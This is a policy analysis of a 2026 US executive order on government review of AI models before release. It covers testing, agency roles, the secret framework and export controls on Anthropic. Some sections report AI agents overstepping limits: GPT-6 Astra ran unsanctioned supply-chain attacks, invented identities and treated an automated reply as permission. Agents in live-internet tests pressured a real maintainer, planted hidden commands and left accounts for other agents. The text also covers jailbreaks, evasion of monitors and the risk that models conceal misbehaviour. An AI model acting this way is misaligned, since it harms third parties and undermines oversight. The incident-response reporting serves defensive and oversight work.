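| Version with safeguards off | What the model is able to do | How well the released product resists misuse | Real damage if the model reaches systems outside the test |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working on a problem) | Whether a bad action followed from a mistake, a misread instruction or a plan | Whether the trace is complete and accurate | Leaks that help competitors copy the model |
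| Weights (the trained parameters) | How the model behaves after further training or without any outside control | Little, given enough time and skill | Permanent loss of control if someone steals a copy |

Tests through a public-style interface mostly measure the safeguards. In December 2025 the British government said that the safeguards of every system UK AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's refusals, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The useful result of such a test is therefore how much effort a bypass takes, since someone with more time may find one that testers missed in a few days.

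Testers need the safeguards turned off to decide whether a model crosses the threshold in the June order. Reasoning traces matter more when testers want to explain a model's behaviour, and the weights matter most for a model that outsiders will be able to retrain.

The American benchmark's tasks are classified, and if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could read them. The agencies could prevent this by running the weights on government computers or by using a sealed server that neither side can fully inspect. Nobody outside the process knows which they chose. On technical grounds alone, remote access with the safeguards off seems enough to tell whether a model is above a threshold, and handing over the weights would add a serious risk of theft for little extra information.

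### Thirty days, ninety days and fourteen

The calendar below is an illustration, since no government has published one. It assumes the test environment is ready and the developer responds quickly.

| Days | Work | Likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Sign the agreement, set up accounts, build and check the test environment | A new simulated network takes months |
| 1–3 | Confirm the model version and the access; make trial runs | Safeguards still partly on, or faults in the tasks |
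| 4–12 | Automated tasks and simulated networks | Long runs, and too few copies of the network |
| 8–20 | Expert testing; examination of the automated runs | Shortage of specialists |
| 18–21 | Report to the developer | Disputes about what a result means |
| 22–28 | Fixes and retest | Retraining takes longer than a week |
| 29–30 | Final assessment; talks about trusted partners | Late results |

Long run times make a 30-day testing period tight. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, ten runs in sequence would take almost 18 days. With ten copies of the network, ten runs would take about two days and a hundred would take almost 18. At the median cost of $429 each, a hundred runs would cost about $43,000, a small sum for a government. Copies of the network and people who can interpret the results are scarcer than money. UK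 AISI has released one tool that stops a test when the estimate is precise enough and another that helps testers find the parts of a long record that deserve a close look.

The 90 days in the May draft would have allowed a second round of fixes and retests, and given specialists time to follow up odd results. They would still not have been enough to build something like Zero Energy from scratch, so if a model passed every test the government already had, a harder one would not have been ready in time. Models also improve a lot in three months. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and 55 per cent in 90.

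Some industry officials wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On the calendar above, 14 days would cover the automated tests and about half the expert work but leave no time for a retest.

The main argument for the 30-day window, which David Sacks reportedly secured, is that it need not delay a release. TechTarget notes that companies plan launches months in advance and already schedule extra evaluations for their most capable models. Government testers could therefore work while the developer finishes its own checks and prepares its servers. This requires the developer to have a nearly finished model a month before the first partners are due to get it. Sending an earlier version would lose less time, but the government would then be testing a different model from the one released.

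In Britain, UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after OpenAI released the model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company released the model with stricter safeguards.

The argument that 30 days is too short is strongest for expert testing. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, but the team attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. It is unclear whether a month of access before release would have been enough to find the flaws the team found. Thirty days is probably enough to decide whether a model crosses a known threshold if the tests are ready, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the model has no serious problem that the testers did not think to look for.

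### What government tests have found

Britain and the United States have tested models together since 2024, when their institutes examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers are meant to inform the government, but according to Cybersecurity Dive, NIST also wants them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", such as fixing flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent.

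In the most worrying result so far, a model carried out attacks without being instructed to. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its public release, with the cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking activity) turned off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on and that was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and posted comments disputing correct security reviews.

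The model may have misunderstood its limits, so UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The model still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Without the reasoning traces, these cases would have looked more like confusion.

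UK AISI considers the main limitation of the result to be that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of them. The concern is reasonable. In April, an open-source AI agent that UK AISI had placed in one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite the institute's initial countermeasures. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because it expects to cause no harm, or behave better because it thinks it is being tested. UK AISI said only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block such an attempt.

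Other tests can give the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its test, so it presumably placed the model in situations like those in which such attacks had happened before. A model can behave well in thousands of routine tasks and still often go wrong in a few that encourage misbehaviour.

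The American review may not measure how often GPT-6 Astra attacks the software supply chain without being asked. The order calls for a benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", which would show that the model can carry out such attacks.

### Tests that reached real people

UK AISI had reason to build that simulation because something similar had just happened in its own tests on the live internet. In late July 2026, it did 122 runs with seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The numbers are small and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so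 the results do not give a reliable rate for either model.

In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

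No agent had escaped from a sandbox. UK AISI had left the internet connection open so that models could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the simulated networks as the target and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits. Flawed instructions cannot fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the instructions were complete.

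The programmer Simon Willison wrote that, with an open internet connection and no classifiers, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". UK AISI partly concedes this, saying it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. The activity began on 25 July, and the alert on 28 July came from general network security because nobody was monitoring the agents in real time. Staff shut down the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring that can block an action.

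Companies have had worse incidents with their own models. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, after a misconfiguration left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security lists both cases, along with an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October. In about half, the agents reached an outside party. The article estimates the true number at more than 80, but this is its writer's own tally, and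 he co-founded Mitiga, a security company that sells protection against such incidents.

American reviewers will face the same hazard if they test covered models with the safeguards off. A fixed deadline may add to the hazard by leaving less time to check whether a network is really closed.

### The ten practices of October 2026

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The title refers to "super intelligence" (SI), the term federal agencies must now use for AI in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. The document concerns "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or undermine human oversight. Those limits can be implicit, according to the National Law Review, so the July runs would probably count as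 incidents even though UK AISI had never told its agents to leave third parties alone.

However, an action counts as instructed if an outside attacker hijacked the agent with hidden commands. This keeps the definition focused on the agent's own behaviour, but it means the definition can cover only part of an incident. In July, one agent tried to plant hidden commands where other AI systems might pick them up. That agent's actions fell within the definition, but if another system had obeyed the commands, its actions might not have.

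The practices follow five phases.

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should give agents only the access their task requires and use fresh infrastructure for each run where possible. They should route any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted destinations. Such a list would probably have stopped most of what happened in July. Operators should also assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should watch in particular for ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. Staff should hold drills, and a run should start only when senior leaders accept the risk.

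**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should define each agent's boundaries and monitor the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. They can also place decoys, called "canaries", where an agent should have no access, so that touching one raises an alarm. Agents must not be able to alter the logs. Because monitors are often AI models themselves, operators should test them with attacks and treat an agent's output as a possible attempt to deceive or disable the monitor.

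**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** The operator should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, cancel any passwords or keys the agent obtained, and remove any hidden ways back in. It should also preserve the weights, logs and test environment as far as the investigation requires, and have human reviewers and a different family of models check the main facts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, on a NIST workshop held in May, helps to explain why containment should be broad and evidence preserved. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the incident, because the same conditions can produce different behaviour the next time.

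**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, the operator should rebuild from verified copies, repair the flaws that the agent used, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. If the incident happened during training and the operator simply penalises the behaviour and carries on, the model may learn to conceal it. The recovery must therefore avoid both reinforcing the behaviour and making it harder to detect.

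Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Operators should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target. They should meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should also publish details as early as feasible.

TechRadar's contributor objects that the document addresses laboratories and offers little to their victims, who were not training or evaluating models. The eighth practice partly addresses this objection, but his examples show how slow notification has been. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

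## Who runs the review and who oversees it

In June 2026 Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the review. He gave only an indirect role to CAISSI, the civilian centre that had tested models for the government since 2024 under earlier names. CAISSI is part of NIST, whose director represents the Commerce Department when the three lead agencies consult other officials. BGR compared the signed order with the May draft and found that the drafters had added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult.

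### Leading, deciding and advising

The table follows the text of the order that the White House sent to the Federal Register.

| Task | Who leads or decides | Who advises | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | Which agency runs the tests, and whether the NSA Director alone sets the threshold |
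| Decide that a model is covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Director of CISA, others in the War Department | How a developer could contest the decision |
| Design the framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | As for the benchmark | Who may change it later |
| Examine a covered model for up to 30 days | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named | Which agency receives the model |
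| Choose trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named | Who has the last word |
| Form Gold Eagle | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | Which budget pays for it |

The NSA Director is the only official who makes a decision alone in the review. The three lead agencies share the other decisions, and Trump named nobody to settle disagreements between them. The order also does not specify who would hold a developer's unreleased model for 30 days. The framework may do so, but in July the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the roles and resources for technical work such as the benchmark were still unclear.

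The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, seems to have more influence in practice than his advisory role suggests. He helped revive the order in May, and the lead agencies consult the White House chief of staff through him. According to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?*, Trump replaced chief of staff Susie Wiles, another of the order's sponsors, with Stephen Miller on 6 November.

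On 4 October, Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They are to coordinate federal AI policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027. None of them runs the Treasury, the NSA or CISA, and the firm mentions no power over the review of individual models. But Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so he could influence the review without the force.

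### An intelligence agency or a civilian tester

The case for the NSA rests on its staff's expertise. The order concerns hacking, and NSA specialists break into foreign computer systems as part of their work. They can judge whether a model has found a new way to attack or has only repeated what other states already do. They can also write test tasks based on classified methods, which a civilian without clearance could not read. Developers who worry about leaks may prefer an agency that is used to keeping secrets, although the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

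The same expertise creates a conflict of interest. An agency that breaks into foreign networks can use zero-days, so a model that finds many of them is valuable to it for reasons other than public safety. Its officials might want to delay a fix or keep a capability secret. No evidence has emerged that this has happened in the review, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

A civilian tester can publish its findings. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times in June, said that CAISI, as the centre was then named, had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts thought this would probably end if the security agencies took more control. The centre's remit also includes biological weapons and other dangers that the June order leaves out. OpenAI wanted the government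 to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said the centre could carry out sophisticated tests. OpenAI has its own reasons to prefer the centre, which it already knows and which belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business.

Others doubt that the choice of agency matters much. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, whichever agency ran it. A month before the order, Hatheway (2026) argued instead in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than trusting a few chief executives. She also pointed out that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into private companies. The resulting shortage of recruits would affect both the NSA and a civilian centre.

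The NSA and a civilian body can divide the work. The NSA is the better judge of whether a model exceeds a classified level of hacking ability. The civilian body is better placed to test what the public has a strong interest in checking, such as how well safeguards hold, or how often a model attacks something without instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in the British simulation. It needs money, stable leadership and permission to publish to do this, and in late 2026 the American centre was short of all three.

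### The American centre in November 2026

On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described a centre with an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. Some officials told the *Journal* that they attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In May Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its week-old announcement of testing agreements with the three companies. The *Journal*'s sources later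 said that White House officials had ordered the removal.

In June, days after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to the *Journal*. Some colleagues resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was working closely together. The centre kept testing models internally.

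The centre did not stop publishing entirely. In July it published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and in October NIST issued the ten practices on control incidents. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and the practices contain no test results, so neither gave the public any information about a new American model. The original explanation for the halt has also become less convincing, because officials said the framework was complete by August, and the centre was still not publishing assessments three months later.

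The centre took its third name since 2023 after Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". The change brought no reported increase in money or authority.

The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. Others think that being closer to the president would give a small and neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

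The record so far supports the critics more. White House officials removed a director and stopped the centre's reports before this arrangement existed, so they already had influence. No extra money has been reported since. An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal one because it may leave no written instruction that an inspector or a congressional committee could request. The more hopeful reading would be more plausible if the centre received a permanent director and a larger budget and began to publish again.

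The centre also needs a clear purpose. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing plays if the White House also encourages companies to hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government centre does not depend on fees from the companies, which can dismiss the evaluators they hire or limit their access. Under a voluntary scheme, however, a company can still refuse the centre access.

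### The British institute

UK AISI is also a civilian body, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It researches the risks of advanced AI and tests models for them. It is not a regulator, so it too relies on developers' cooperation. The Associated Press's ratio implies a budget of about $80 million a year, which pays for slow work such as building Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network.

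The two bodies differ more in what they publish. UK AISI names the models it tests and publishes detailed results, and after its own tests reached real people in July, it published an account of its mistakes. Developers have not stopped giving it access because of this openness. OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, before release, and the institute then published the results. American officials could therefore publish more without necessarily losing access. But the comparison is limited because the leading developers are mostly American, so British officials have less reason to protect them and less power to punish them.

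### The unpublished framework

The rules of the review are also secret. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits in late July. Semafor's sources said on 4 August that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the final version differed from the draft.

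White House staff briefed companies later that day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia took part and that officials planned to share the details only with companies in the process. The order does not require them to publish the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The same officials said they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

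*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. By that account, classification was not the reason the framework was withheld.

On 9 September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to release the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The White House had not done so by the next day. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He called the process "productive".

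Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, has made the strongest attempt to obtain the framework's text. It requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The group claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order gives officials no such power, but outsiders cannot check whether officials are acting as if they had it without seeing the framework.

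The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, describes an index of 30 records totalling 60 pages, all of which the government withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and said it came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

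The government relied on three exemptions to withhold the framework, covering classified information, information that another law protects, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The first is hard to reconcile with Constantin's August report that the framework was unclassified, unless that report was wrong or officials later classified some of it. The third does not clearly cover a finished document that officials had already discussed with outside companies. A judge may have to decide whether either exemption applies. As of 6 November, the framework remained unpublished.

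### Questions from Congress

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), followed the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and they put nine questions to the administration. Among other things, they wanted to know:

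- what standards officials use to decide that a model is a national security risk, and under which laws they can restrict it;
- which agencies and officials evaluate models and make the decisions;
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can present evidence, fix a problem or appeal;
- how officials record changes to a model that they request informally.

In *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators had written to ask how far the industry had influenced the framework. They did not address the letter to the Director of the NSA, although he decides which models are covered. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No formal reply appears to have been made public. The closest thing to an answer came the next day, when officials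 told companies that the framework would stay private.

Much of what an overseer needs could be public without revealing any test tasks. The framework's text and its legal basis would show what officials may ask of a company. A log of reviews, published after each model's release, could list the model, the agency that tested it, the dates and any changes officials requested. Outsiders could then see whether one developer waited 30 days while a rival waited three. The names of the trusted partners would show who gained from early access, although some operators of important systems might have good security reasons to stay anonymous.

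The benchmark is a harder case. Members of Congress with access to classified information could examine the threshold and the scores on either side of it, ideally with help from technical staff who do not work for the NSA or a developer. They would also need both the centre's original findings and any version the White House had edited, because they could not detect political interference from the final report alone. The five senators could only ask for these records, because their party was in the minority. Democrats won both houses in November, so their committee chairs can issue subpoenas from January, though the White House could contest them in court.

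## What a voluntary framework can and cannot enforce

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Trump could tell the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a review, and he could dismiss officials who refused. He could not use the order to make a private company submit a model, because a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to impose duties on people outside the government. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1952, when it held that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. In the June order, Trump cited no statute that would let officials require a review, so participation is formally voluntary for developers.

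Officials still have powers over AI companies under other laws, and the Commerce Department and the Pentagon both used such powers against Anthropic in 2026. Developers deciding whether to accept a review have reason to study those cases.

### The limits written into the order

Section 3(c) of the White House text, the clause against licensing, restricts only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 does more to define the order's legal force. Section 5(b) requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so if no law let the NSA demand an unreleased model before 2 June, the NSA still could not demand one afterwards. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already had, including the power to control exports.

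Section 5(c) gives no one a right to enforce the order against the government. This hurts developers as well as critics of the industry. If officials kept a model that a company had lent them for 45 days, breaching the 30-day limit, or began to treat the review as compulsory, breaching section 3(c), the company could not sue under the order. It would have to rely on a contract with the government or on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that exceed the agency's authority.

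The table sets the powers missing from the order beside those that officials might find elsewhere.

| What officials might want to do | Power under the order | Possible power elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Make a developer hand over a model | None | Perhaps the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to require reports of test results |
| Delay or block a release | None | Export controls, if foreigners would have access |
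| Fine a company for declining review | None | None for declining; penalties for breaking an export directive |
| Make a foreign developer submit a model | None | Little; rules on imported technology could restrict use in the United States |

The unpublished framework cannot add anything to the middle column because it is based on the same order. A developer could still bind itself by signing an agreement with the government, which officials could then enforce.

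### The directive of 12 June

Commerce used its export powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On 9 June Anthropic had released two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

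At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

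The letter was an "is informed" notice, by which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
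- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the demonstration the company had reviewed as minor and already known.

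Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter that called the threat overstated. Commerce has not published its own evidence, but if the executives were right, the directive removed a product from the market over an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

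Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said of the decision. He told the committee that the government had assessed the risk itself, and that such assessments were the job of CAISI, the testing centre inside Commerce. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre may have worried about what the model could do once someone got past the safeguards, or may have formed its view of them after 12 June.

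Kessler also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because the rules do not require them to. Under the June order, several agencies must consult one another before the NSA Director can label a model as covered. Commerce has only an advisory role in that process, but it was able to cut off all users' access to two models without the same consultation.

### How the controls ended

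On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He gave no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

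Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company promised government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and significant computing power for government research.

The June order invites developers to offer much of this voluntarily. Anthropic's promises are hard to call voluntary, because it made them while Commerce controlled whether it could sell its best models. They also partly continued earlier cooperation. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had let officials attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this had not protected it from the directive.

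### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive depended on an unusual reading of export law. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, even if it sends nothing abroad. But a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only answers to their questions, not the model's weights, architecture or source code.

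BIS had earlier told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three such advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the bureau's website in June. It adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power.

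Commerce's best argument is that a foreign laboratory could train a copy of a model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The possibility of distillation therefore probably does not make access to a model a deemed export either. The essay concedes that letting a foreign employee handle the weights probably is a release of technology, so the directive had a stronger legal basis as applied to some of Anthropic's own staff.

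The second ground, the rule on military intelligence, concerns a list of countries, but the directive covered every foreign person, including a Canadian lawyer or a British bank. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice procedure for emerging technologies. It also asked whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether they had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn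 the directive. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which left a court very little time to rule.

These objections might have won in court, but Anthropic would have lost its sales in the meantime. The government could also make a future directive harder to challenge. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control based on technical parameters, so that all developers would know what level of capability concerns the government. Congress could also pass the remote access bill. A published control would at least apply to every company.

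### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of its next model series, GPT-5.6, though no directive required it to. It had been showing the models to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to ensure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

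On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes the weaker claim that they were partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes the same statement and reports OpenAI's explanation that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The three accounts are compatible if OpenAI chose to follow whatever feedback it received.

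OpenAI said this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and people who defend computer systems. It went along with the process because it thought complying was the quickest way to a broad release. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared the launch after further tests and talks, and that OpenAI planned the general release for 9 July. The restriction lasted 13 days.

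OpenAI presented the arrangement as a temporary step towards the framework, which did not yet exist. Officials saw the model first, then trusted partners, then the public, which was close to the sequence Trump had ordered. But in June OpenAI also waited for the White House to clear the general release, a step the order does not include.

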